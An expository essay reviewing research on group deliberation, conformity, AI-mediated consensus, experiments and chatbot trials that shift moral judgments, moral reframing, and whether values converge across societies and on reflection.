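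Mercier and Sperber, two cognitive scientists, argue that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments for others and to judge the arguments others give. They think this is why people reason badly alone and much better in a group. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Every sample, including European managers and psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

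Nobody can prove an answer to a question of judgment, so people rely on other cues. For questions of perception and general knowledge, Trouche and colleagues cite research showing that an average of the members' individual answers, weighted by confidence, comes fairly close to the group's answer. Whether a carbon tax is fair is a question of judgment, but how much it would add to the price of a litre of petrol is mostly arithmetic. It makes sense to settle questions of the second kind first.

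### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gives the basic procedure, and Goyal and colleagues describe an online version of it:

1. Organisers recruit a representative sample and survey their opinions. Ideally, they randomly assign some people to a control group.
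2. Participants read briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups. Online, a group has 5 to 12 people, and an automated moderator keeps a queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds.
4. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

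In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues in a poll of this kind called America in One Room. *DeliberationBench* cites it as evidence that deliberation can bring views on polarized policies significantly closer together if the policies are complex and not mainly symbols of identity.

The two polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, both run with help from the technology company Meta, had more mixed results. In 2022, people from 32 countries discussed bullying and safety in virtual reality, and in 2023 people from four countries discussed generative AI. The table compares people who took part in the discussions with people who answered the survey twice without discussing it.

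| | 2022, discussion | 2022, survey only | 2023, discussion | 2023, survey only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Pairs of people who kept their order | 62% | 65% | 66% | 69% |

In 2022, views typically converged less among people who had discussed the issues than among those who had only answered questions about them, but in 2023 they converged more. In both years, the results varied more from question to question with discussion than without it, so discussion seems to have moved people closer together on some questions and further apart on others.

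The most consistent finding is that discussion reshuffled who agreed with whom. Rank correlation was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The difference was small, though. Based on the median correlations, discussion changed the order of only about two or three more pairs of people in every hundred (last row of the table).

These measures also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022, the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. Discussion can help people form a view, but these measures don't count that as either convergence or divergence.

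### What the reasons contributed

To find out what changed people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues used a third poll, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. They had an AI model rate how much 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions supported the proposals. Groups whose statements were more favourable to a proposal tended to move further in its favour. One extra point of average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on the 0–10 opinion scale, and 1.2 points among people who hadn't spoken about the proposal.

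The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, but not in groups whose statements contained more new ideas. Goyal and colleagues conclude that organisers should encourage people to give reasons. However, they measured justification only by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point, so the result may reflect storytelling as much as sound reasoning.

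The analysis is also observational, since this poll had no control group and nobody randomly assigned groups to hear good or bad reasons. The briefing materials may have changed people's minds before they spoke, in which case their favourable statements resulted from the change. Looking only at the silent members helps, because the model rated only what others said, but the silent members had read the same materials as the speakers.

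### Why eighty studies point both ways

*Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review led by the political scientist Didier Caluwaerts, covers 80 studies of group discussion, from classroom exercises of less than an hour to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Among the 67 studies that found an effect, discussion increased polarization in 29 and reduced it in 31.

The results are split partly because the studies measure different things. Of the 53 studies of opinion polarization, 27 measured whether a group moved towards one extreme, and 19 measured whether its members moved towards opposite poles. A group like those in Boulder, whose members became both more extreme and more alike, would count as polarized by the first definition and as less polarized by the second. Discussion also reduced hostility between groups more often (in 54% of the studies that measured it) than it reduced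 differences of opinion (34%).

The design of the discussion mattered too, as the table shows. The remaining studies in each row had no conclusive result.

| Design | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded members | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed members | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
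| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

The figures count studies without accounting for the size of their effects, and studies with one good design feature tend to have others. Political scientists, who mostly hope that deliberation works, tend to use mixed groups, facilitators and briefings. Psychologists looking for group polarization often leave these out. Researchers in each discipline mostly found what they expected, and journals may have been more willing to publish such results. A facilitator might also hint at the outcome the researchers want. Of the 80 studies, 71 measured opinions only right after the discussion.

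### Agreeing on a text

Google DeepMind researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler tested whether AI could mediate, using a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The group then criticises the most promising draft, and the system revises it.

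Researchers tested AI mediation in 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That figure measures which statements people preferred, not how many people agreed with either.

People can all agree on a text without changing their views. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax could all sign a statement that any such tax should protect poor households, then vote on opposite sides the next day. Researchers can tell whether views have converged only by asking people about the tax itself before and after the discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that Tessler's groups were less divided on the issues afterwards. So at least some views seem to have changed,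 though the Goyal control groups are a reason to ask how much of that change would have happened anyway.

The statement can also mislead readers who take it for the group's average view. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its share, which may be a good way to get dissenters to sign.

Another obstacle is getting people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was going to facilitate it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. The people who do turn up may therefore be unusually easy for an AI to bring together. Some philosophers also object to building a system to maximise consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument that such a system conflicts with Habermas's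 own idea of deliberation, in which people reason together freely and nobody steers them towards agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with an alternative, Pol.is, in which people vote on each other's statements and the software maps the clusters of opinion without trying to merge them.

### How conformity can look like persuasion

Groups can produce agreement without anyone giving a reason. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. Other participants each sat with seven people who were secretly working for Asch. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, these participants were wrong 36.8% of the time.

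Some people who go along with a group only pretend to agree, while others are persuaded because they think so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Sunstein describes how the two can combine. Suppose one person says a waste dump is dangerous. A second has doubts but keeps quiet to stay on good terms. A third takes the silence for agreement and says the dump is dangerous too. A fourth then sees three people who seem to agree, although only the first had any independent reason for the view.

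People who only pretend to agree with a group may answer differently in private. Stoner's students moved towards risk in private, and the liberals and conservatives in the 2010 paper became more extreme even when anonymous, so pretending can't fully explain group polarization. But someone who sincerely defers to the majority will give the same answer in private, so telling deference from persuasion takes a different test. Trouche and colleagues gave people new problems with the same structure after their group discussions. Many who had adopted the right answer could solve the new problems alone, which they couldn't have done by copying.

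Another test is to let people see each other's answers without discussing them. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Running a discussion, and spotting false consensus

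The evidence favours mixed groups for deciding whether to do something, ideally with similar numbers on each side. Sunstein admits that choosing which sides to include requires some prior judgment about which views are reasonable. Like-minded groups can still be useful. Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out that people who share a goal often disagree about practical matters, and that discussing these disagreements shouldn't polarize them.

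A balanced briefing gives members arguments they would not have thought of. Sunstein suggests this is why Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize. A moderator can stop a few people from doing all the talking, and an automated queue does this with less risk of hinting at the right answer. Members should privately write down their views before anyone speaks and vote by secret ballot at the end.

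The clearest sign of false consensus is a gap between what people say in the meeting and how they vote in private. Silence is another sign. In the 2021 poll, an average of 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, and according to *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), online discussions often reflect the views of a few very active users. If members give different answers when each is asked what the agreed statement commits the group to, they have probably agreed only on the wording.

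Finally, departures can make a group look closer to agreement, so it helps to check who has left. If the five people who scored their support for a carbon tax at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 form a committee, and the person at 2 gets fed up and quits, average support rises from 5 to 5.75 and the variance falls from 5 to 2.9, although nobody has changed their mind.

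## Changing someone's values

Telling people what you value, and why, probably doesn't often make them value it much more. Experiments have raised the importance people give to a value, but usually only modestly, and few checked whether the change lasted. Moral arguments are better at changing people's opinion of a particular practice, and sometimes what they do about it. One likely reason is that a good argument starts from something the listener already cares about.

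### How values are measured, and how stable they are

The psychologist Milton Rokeach (1918–1988) measured values by asking people to rank them. One of his lists had 18 goals, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace. Most researchers now use Schwartz's questionnaires, which ask for ratings instead. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. In one, people rate 57 values from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the other, they read short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman to whom success matters a great deal, and say how similar they are to each one.

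Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Concern for other people and nature sits opposite power and achievement, while novelty and independence sit opposite security, conformity and tradition. Someone who gives more importance to one side usually gives less to the other. We learn little about a person's priorities if they rate everything highly, so researchers often compare each value with that person's average.

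Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The correlation between people's first and last scores on a value averaged 0.44. Between the first two surveys, only a year apart, it was 0.53. If few people's values really change in a year, most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is noise in the answers. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 to correct for this noise gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable the values themselves were over the 12 years.

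Younger adults' values change more. The 12-year correlation was 0.34 in the youngest generation, and Smallenbroek and colleagues found that Germans' values kept changing until about age 40. But *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations*, covering 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high stability even through potentially life-changing transitions. If such events change an adult's values only a little, one conversation is unlikely to change them more.

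### Experiments that try to change values

Rokeach thought that people would change their values if they noticed an inconsistency that made them dissatisfied with themselves. In experiments in the late 1960s, students at Michigan State University ranked the 18 values and then saw the average ranking of their fellow students, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than other people's, and invited them to look at their own rankings with that in mind. Equality rose in their rankings and was still higher 15 to 17 months later. These students were also more likely than a control group to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wrote months later inviting them to join.

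Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984), in *The great American values test*, tested the method on television. In 1979, stations in one part of Washington State broadcast a half-hour programme that confronted viewers with Americans' value rankings, while a comparable city didn't receive it. Viewers came to rank equality and a world of beauty higher. Two or three months later, organisations working for related causes wrote to ask for money, and people who had watched the whole programme gave more than people who hadn't watched. But people chose whether to watch, so some of the difference may be because those who watched it all were already more likely to give.

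*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 later experiments based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows four of the approaches, with effects in standard deviations where the review gives them.

| Researchers | What participants did | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maio and colleagues | Compared their ranking with an invented ranking by their peers, read a short essay on the target value, and wrote about why their peers might hold it | Target value rose, opposite value fell | Not measured |
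| Arieli and colleagues | Read about the benefits of helping, recalled a time they had helped, and wrote an essay to persuade others | Concern for others rose by 0.53 | 0.43 after four weeks, in a separate experiment |
| Döring and Hillbrink | Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Concern for all people and nature rose by 0.40 | Not measured |
| Hirose | Imagined how it would feel to achieve each value | Importance of values rose | Only three values still higher after three months |

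Most effects were small to medium. In another of Arieli's experiments, the same half-hour task also made people more likely to behave helpfully. But most participants were undergraduates, no experiment had more than 276 people, and seven of the 25 didn't measure values beforehand. Russo and colleagues also warn that journals may not have published the failures. And students who have just spent half an hour writing in praise of kindness can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In a later trial, during the Covid-19 pandemic, similar tasks raised the importance people placed on security, conformity and tradition but didn't raise their concern for others.

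None of the experiments in the review had one person simply tell another what they value and why. Maio's essay comes closest, but participants were also told that their peers agreed with it. Arieli's participants did much of the persuading themselves. So these results are better evidence that values can shift through reflection, apparent consensus and writing one's own case than that they can shift through hearing someone else's.

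Some of the experiments also support the idea that people have few arguments ready for values that everyone around them shares, because they have never had to defend them. In two experiments, a message attacking equality lowered people's regard for it. In two others, people who wrote down or read reasons about equality before reading such an attack valued it more afterwards than a control group did. Asking listeners to defend a value before challenging it may therefore make them harder to persuade.

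### Chatbots that argue about right and wrong

Two recent trials used AI to argue about ethics. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. To score the answers, they used a standard method that compares two kinds of dilemma: some in which causing harm would do more good overall, and some in which it wouldn't. A person's inclination towards consequences, *U*, and towards rules, *D*, are:

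$$U = p_{\text{less good}} - p_{\text{more good}} \qquad D = \frac{p_{\text{more good}}}{1 - U}$$

Here *p* is the share of dilemmas of each kind in which the person rejects the harm. Someone who rejects the harm in nine out of ten dilemmas where it does less good and six out of ten where it does more has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.86.

The two groups started with nearly identical scores. After the conversations, each group had moved in the direction its chatbot argued for, leaving them 0.90 standard deviations apart on *D* and 0.98 apart on *U*. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Both chatbots persuaded people, and the groups disagreed more as a result.

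Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the principles. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may have remembered what they had concluded about each. A second experiment is better evidence that something more general had changed, because the shifts carried over into people's evaluations of social policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had both harsh and mild ratings to shift, the mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks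 later.

Regression to the mean would also make high ratings fall and low ratings rise. The control conversations alone can't rule this out, because the initial ratings of their scenarios averaged near the middle of the scale, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do. Despite the paper's title, they measured judgments of particular acts rather than values. Someone can decide that promoting a relative is less bad than they had thought and still care about fairness as much as before.

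### Moral arguments and what people do afterwards

The best evidence that moral argument affects behaviour comes from a study of students' lunch receipts. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided students in four large philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, and the other read one arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group then discussed its article for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

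About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. In records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, meat purchases fell only among those who had studied meat. The groups did not differ in how they used $10 restaurant vouchers. In each group, 10% used theirs on vegetarian food, but only a third of the students redeemed them.

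The follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), addressed two doubts about the first. In the first study, all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians, and many students watched a video with footage from factory farms. In the follow-up, most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and only half of the classes saw the video. The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

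| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up, students not taking the courses | 52% | 53% |

The teachers' own diets made no detectable difference to what students bought. The film didn't affect opinions either. Across classes with and without the film, the share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film may have affected purchases, though. In classes without it, the fall shown in the table could be due to chance, although a fall from 30% to 25% across purchases of any size was barely statistically significant. Only 113 students in those classes had usable receipts.

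Students' changed opinions were a poor predictor of what they ate. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who called eating meat unethical contained meat, compared with 26% for students who didn't. A class's effect on purchases may last, at least when the arguments are about climate and health. At another Californian college, a class on those subjects reduced students' meat purchases. The first year's records suggested that these purchases were gradually rising again, but an analysis covering three years found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

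Charitable giving was harder to influence. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), people read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or an unrelated text. In early results, people who read the story gave away about $4.50 of a possible $10 bonus. Those who read the argument gave about a dollar less, no more than people who read a passage from a physics textbook.

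Schwitzgebel and colleagues then held a contest for a better argument, which drew 90 entries. The rules banned stories, real people and vivid descriptions. According to Nautilus, the five finalists raised average gifts to between $3.32 and $3.98, compared with $2.58 in the control group. In the winning entry, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer pointed out that $25 can save a child in a poor country from going blind from an infection called trachoma, then asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. The winner's lead over the next best arguments was too small to mean much, but all five clearly did better than no argument.

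The winning argument relies on a value readers are assumed to hold already, rather than a new one. If they would pay a great deal to save their own child's sight, why should another child's sight be worth so little? The article about meat is similar. Its argument is that the pleasure of a taste can't justify enormous suffering, and most students presumably thought suffering was bad before they enrolled. None of these studies measured values in Rokeach's or Schwartz's sense, so they can't show whether any values changed.

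### Do the reasons do the work?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly come up with reasons afterwards to justify them. In one demonstration, people heard about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many said it was wrong, gave reasons the story had already ruled out, and still said so when they had no reasons left.

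One reply is that these people did have reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would be unharmed. Another reply is that arguments can change even this judgment. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene found that people judged the siblings less harshly after a strong argument than after a weak one, provided they had time to think it over.

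The behaviour of professional ethicists fits Haidt's view better. In earlier studies by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, from giving to charity to returning library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

After the first meat study, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that social influence had probably mattered most, then the video, then rational argument. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part. The follow-up gives their view some support, since opinions changed just as much without the film and purchases fell even when the teacher ate meat. But it can't separate the effect of the article from the effect of the 50 minutes students spent hearing what their classmates thought. The charity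 contest can test the effect of arguments without group discussion, because people read them alone and online.

This is consistent with Haidt's model, in which arguments can persuade, mainly by giving the listener a new intuition. Imagining one's own child going blind would do that, but it is also a premise in the trachoma argument, so the donations can't show whether the argument worked through intuition or reasoning. The difference may not matter much to someone choosing what to say, because under either account it makes sense to start from something the listener already feels strongly about.

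People's values can also shift without any argument. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, volunteers who took a single dose of psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, reported more concern for others than a placebo group, and the difference remained 85 days later. But people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so the volunteers' expectations may explain some of what they reported.

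### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values that the listener holds, even if the speaker supports it for other reasons. Environmental campaigners, for example, usually talk about harm and fairness. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer instead tried a message about purity, which described contamination and the need to clean it up. American conservatives who read it became about as favourable to environmental protection as liberals were. Feinberg and Willer later used the same approach in arguments meant to persuade liberals to support making English the official language of the United States. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) applied it to the 2016 presidential election, using arguments intended to weaken people's support for their own side's candidate.

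When reframing works, the two sides agree about a policy without agreeing any more closely about values. A conservative can back a clean water law because pollution is disgusting without becoming more concerned about fairness to the poor. That is a success if the aim is to pass the law, but the agreement may not extend to the next question. The same allies could easily disagree about whether to spend more on a poor district whose water is already clean enough not to disgust anyone, just as the groups in the Bloomfield Track dispute disagreed about the road even though both put the environment first.

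The evidence for moral reframing is favourable but uneven. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, conclude that reframed messages have generally changed attitudes more than other messages have. Some experiments have found effects on recycling and on donations to an environmental charity, while other studies have had weaker or mixed results. A related technique has a worse record. Researchers reported in 2016 that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about restoring the past than to ones about the future, but later teams failed to replicate some of those findings. In the large British study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. Reframing may matter most when people reject a policy because they associate it with the other side's morality,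 which would not have been true of many of that study's 707 issues.

People seldom reframe their arguments of their own accord. Feinberg and Willer found that few did so even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. This may be because some people don't think of it and others dislike the idea. When Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use a reframed message, those who objected were worried about their integrity, since using one can mean endorsing values they don't hold. A speaker can avoid this problem by saying openly, "This isn't my main reason, but it seems to follow from yours."

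Values also seem to matter in arguments where nobody has planned a strategy. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used an AI model to label the values people expressed on the forum ChangeMyView. Commenters who changed a poster's mind tended to express values closer to the poster's from the start, and the two grew more alike as the conversation went on. These commenters stayed fairly close to the values they usually expressed elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and successful conversations were also longer, which gave people more time to pick up each other's language. Still, it suggests the best person to make a case may be someone who already shares the listener's values and doesn't need to reframe it.

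### A changed value or a changed belief?

Suppose Nora supports a carbon tax because she cares about wildlife. Her neighbour Paul opposes it. He likes wildlife too, but cares more about the country's security and his fuel bills. Nora tells him that the tax would cut oil imports from hostile countries. "I hadn't thought of that," Paul says. "All right, I'd vote for it."

Nora shouldn't conclude yet that Paul has come to agree with her. The model from Druckman, which treats an attitude as a weighted sum, shows why. Each cell below multiplies how much something matters to Paul by how good he thinks the tax is in that respect, on a scale from −5 to 5.

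| | Security | Wildlife | Cost | Attitude to the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 × 0 | 0.1 × 4 | 0.3 × −3 | −0.5 |
| After, if a belief changed | 0.6 × 2 | 0.1 × 4 | 0.3 × −3 | 0.7 |
| After, if his values changed | 0.3 × 0 | 0.4 × 4 | 0.3 × −3 | 0.7 |

Paul's support for the tax is the same in the last two rows, so Nora can't tell which row describes him by asking whether he supports it. She needs to ask about a case in which his answer would differ between the two rows. She asks, "Suppose it turned out that the tax made no difference to oil imports. Would you still want it?"

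If Paul answers, "No, then it's just a bigger fuel bill," she has changed his belief about what serves a value he already held. His support will last only as long as the belief does, so she should make sure what she told him about imports is true. If he says, "Yes, I've been thinking about what you said about the forests," his values may have changed.

Paul's values may also not have changed. He might only be trying to be polite, or he might have cared about forests all along without connecting them to the tax. A better test is a new choice in which he has to give something up for wildlife and security isn't a factor, such as whether he would accept a longer drive to work to keep a road out of a nature reserve. Ideally, Nora would have asked him that before they discussed the tax, and would ask again a month later. If he refused the longer drive the first time and accepts it the second, and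 nothing else has changed his mind about roads or reserves, she has some evidence that he now values wildlife more.

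## Whether values converge across societies and on reflection

Over the past forty years, values have changed in many repeatedly surveyed countries, but the countries haven't become more alike. Within countries, much of the lasting change happens because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Philosophers disagree about whether people who knew all the facts and thought hard enough would end up with the same values, and surveys can't settle that. People whose values continue to differ can often still reach a deal that each side prefers to fighting.

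### Changing without becoming alike

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that two dimensions account for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty measures of basic values. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from emphasizing survival and security to emphasizing self-expression, including tolerance and personal freedom. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), the same two dimensions emerged from a later round of surveys that included 23 more countries.

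Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used data from 65 societies to test two ideas. Karl Marx and others expected economic development to transform culture everywhere, while Max Weber and others thought cultural traditions had a lasting influence of their own. Inglehart and Baker found evidence for both. Richer societies had moved away from absolute norms and towards tolerance and trust, but a Protestant, Catholic, Confucian or communist past still influenced a society's values. Inglehart and Welzel (2012), in *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions*, also conclude that both schools are right. Both can be right if societies changed in the same direction without converging.

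More recent data suggest that countries' values have moved further apart. Researchers analyzed 40 questions that the survey had asked in all seven waves up to 2022, using answers from the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. For each question, they put the answers on a common scale, averaged them within each country, and measured the standard deviation across countries. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Views on divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven that diverged most.

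Countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the survey's first figures for each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Societies can also grow apart while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

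Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region grew more alike. Income per head rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong, but their values changed differently, so getting richer evidently doesn't have the same effect on values everywhere.

These figures don't show that countries will keep drifting apart. Much of the increase came in the earlier waves, and the pace has slowed. The gap could eventually shrink if every country is becoming more tolerant and some just started sooner, but that explanation doesn't fit the data very well so far, because average support for these more permissive values has been roughly stable in Asia and Africa. Values not covered by these questions might also have converged. Because the measure compares national averages and counts each country once, it doesn't show whether the world's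 people have grown further apart. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

### Changed minds and new generations

A country's values can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40% of a country's adults were born before 1950 and the rest later. Support for a carbon tax is 20% in the older group and 50% in the younger. Over the next twenty years, many of the older group die, and new adults support the tax at the same rate as the younger group, so national support rises from 38% toward 50%.

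| | Older share | Younger share | Support, older | Support, younger | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 20 years later, if nobody changes their mind | 10% | 90% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| 20 years later, if support also rises within each group | 10% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 57% |

In the second row, support rises by 9 points without any persuasion. In the third, it rises by 19 points, and a simple formula splits the total into two parts:

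$$\text{total change} = \sum_c \bar{w}_c\,\Delta s_c \;+\; \sum_c \bar{s}_c\,\Delta w_c$$

Here *w* is a group's share of the population and *s* is its level of support. A bar means the average of the first and last figures, and Δ means the change between them. The first sum is the change within groups, which is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 10 points. The second is the effect of one generation replacing another, which is 25 × (−0.3) + 55 × 0.3 = 9 points. The total is 19 points, so a campaigner who looked only at the total could claim almost twice as much persuasion as had taken place.

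The net change within a group hides people who moved in opposite directions. To see them, researchers need a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed each person three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, whereas if they are only wavering or misreading the question, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

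One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given their new answer again at the third interview by chance. 147 people did, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample. That estimate is probably a little low, because some of the other 129 people who kept their new answer may also have changed their minds. If everyone who really changed their mind kept their new answer, and half of the others did, then about 37 people changed their minds, which is still under 2% of the sample.

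There was no evidence of lasting change on 40% of the questions, and no question showed it in more than 5% of people. On some questions, including political ideology, the evidence of change disappeared after age 30. But the method has an important limitation. If everyone's answers shifted equally in the same direction, it would count that as no change. This is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, where only some people can switch in a given direction.

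Other researchers think adults change more than this. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels that followed people for longer and concluded that new experiences can have lasting effects. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sets of results are close. People in Lersch's data changed by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Edelmann and colleagues then examined 609 questions from five countries. After they set aside temporary fluctuations, changes during the years of study accounted for an average of less than 10% of the differences in people's answers.

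These findings make it less likely that ordinary arguments are constantly changing people's values, though small changes can add up. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, in the same direction, support would rise by 10 points in twenty years, as much as the change within groups in the example.

Attitudes to same-sex marriage are an exception. Answers to all six of the survey's questions on gay rights showed evidence of lasting individual change, and the evidence for the marriage question was among the strongest. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising quickly in the United States, but Kiley and Vaisey found much less evidence that individuals had changed their minds about it and attribute the rise mainly to new generations. They suggest that gay rights were different because the issue was so prominent and political leaders were changing their positions.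 That is plausible, but a panel study can't show which of these influences mattered, or whether conversations with gay friends and relatives mattered more.

Even here, persuasion didn't bring the two American parties together. According to the Pew figures in Coppock's 2019 draft, support for same-sex marriage rose by 0.9 percentage points a year more among Democrats than among Republicans, or about 14 points between 2001 and 2017. People may also have changed their attitude without changing their values, for example by coming to see marriage as a question of fairness.

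### Would informed, reflective people agree?

Nobody in these surveys had all the relevant facts or unlimited time to think. Several philosophers have argued that people with both would agree much more than we do now.

The philosopher Peter Railton distinguishes what people want from what is good for them. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, considering what to want in the real Lonnie's position, would want him to drink clear fluids. On this view, what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want for them. Different things would be good for people with different tastes, but everyone could in principle agree on what is good for each person. Railton adds that what is morally right depends on everyone's interests, counted equally.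 People could also agree on what is right without caring enough to act on it.

Michael Smith goes further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that we would all want it done in those circumstances if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts, and has thought their desires through until they fit together. Smith is optimistic that such people would agree, because argument has helped to resolve entrenched moral disagreements before, such as those over slavery. If they would not agree, on this account there are no moral facts.

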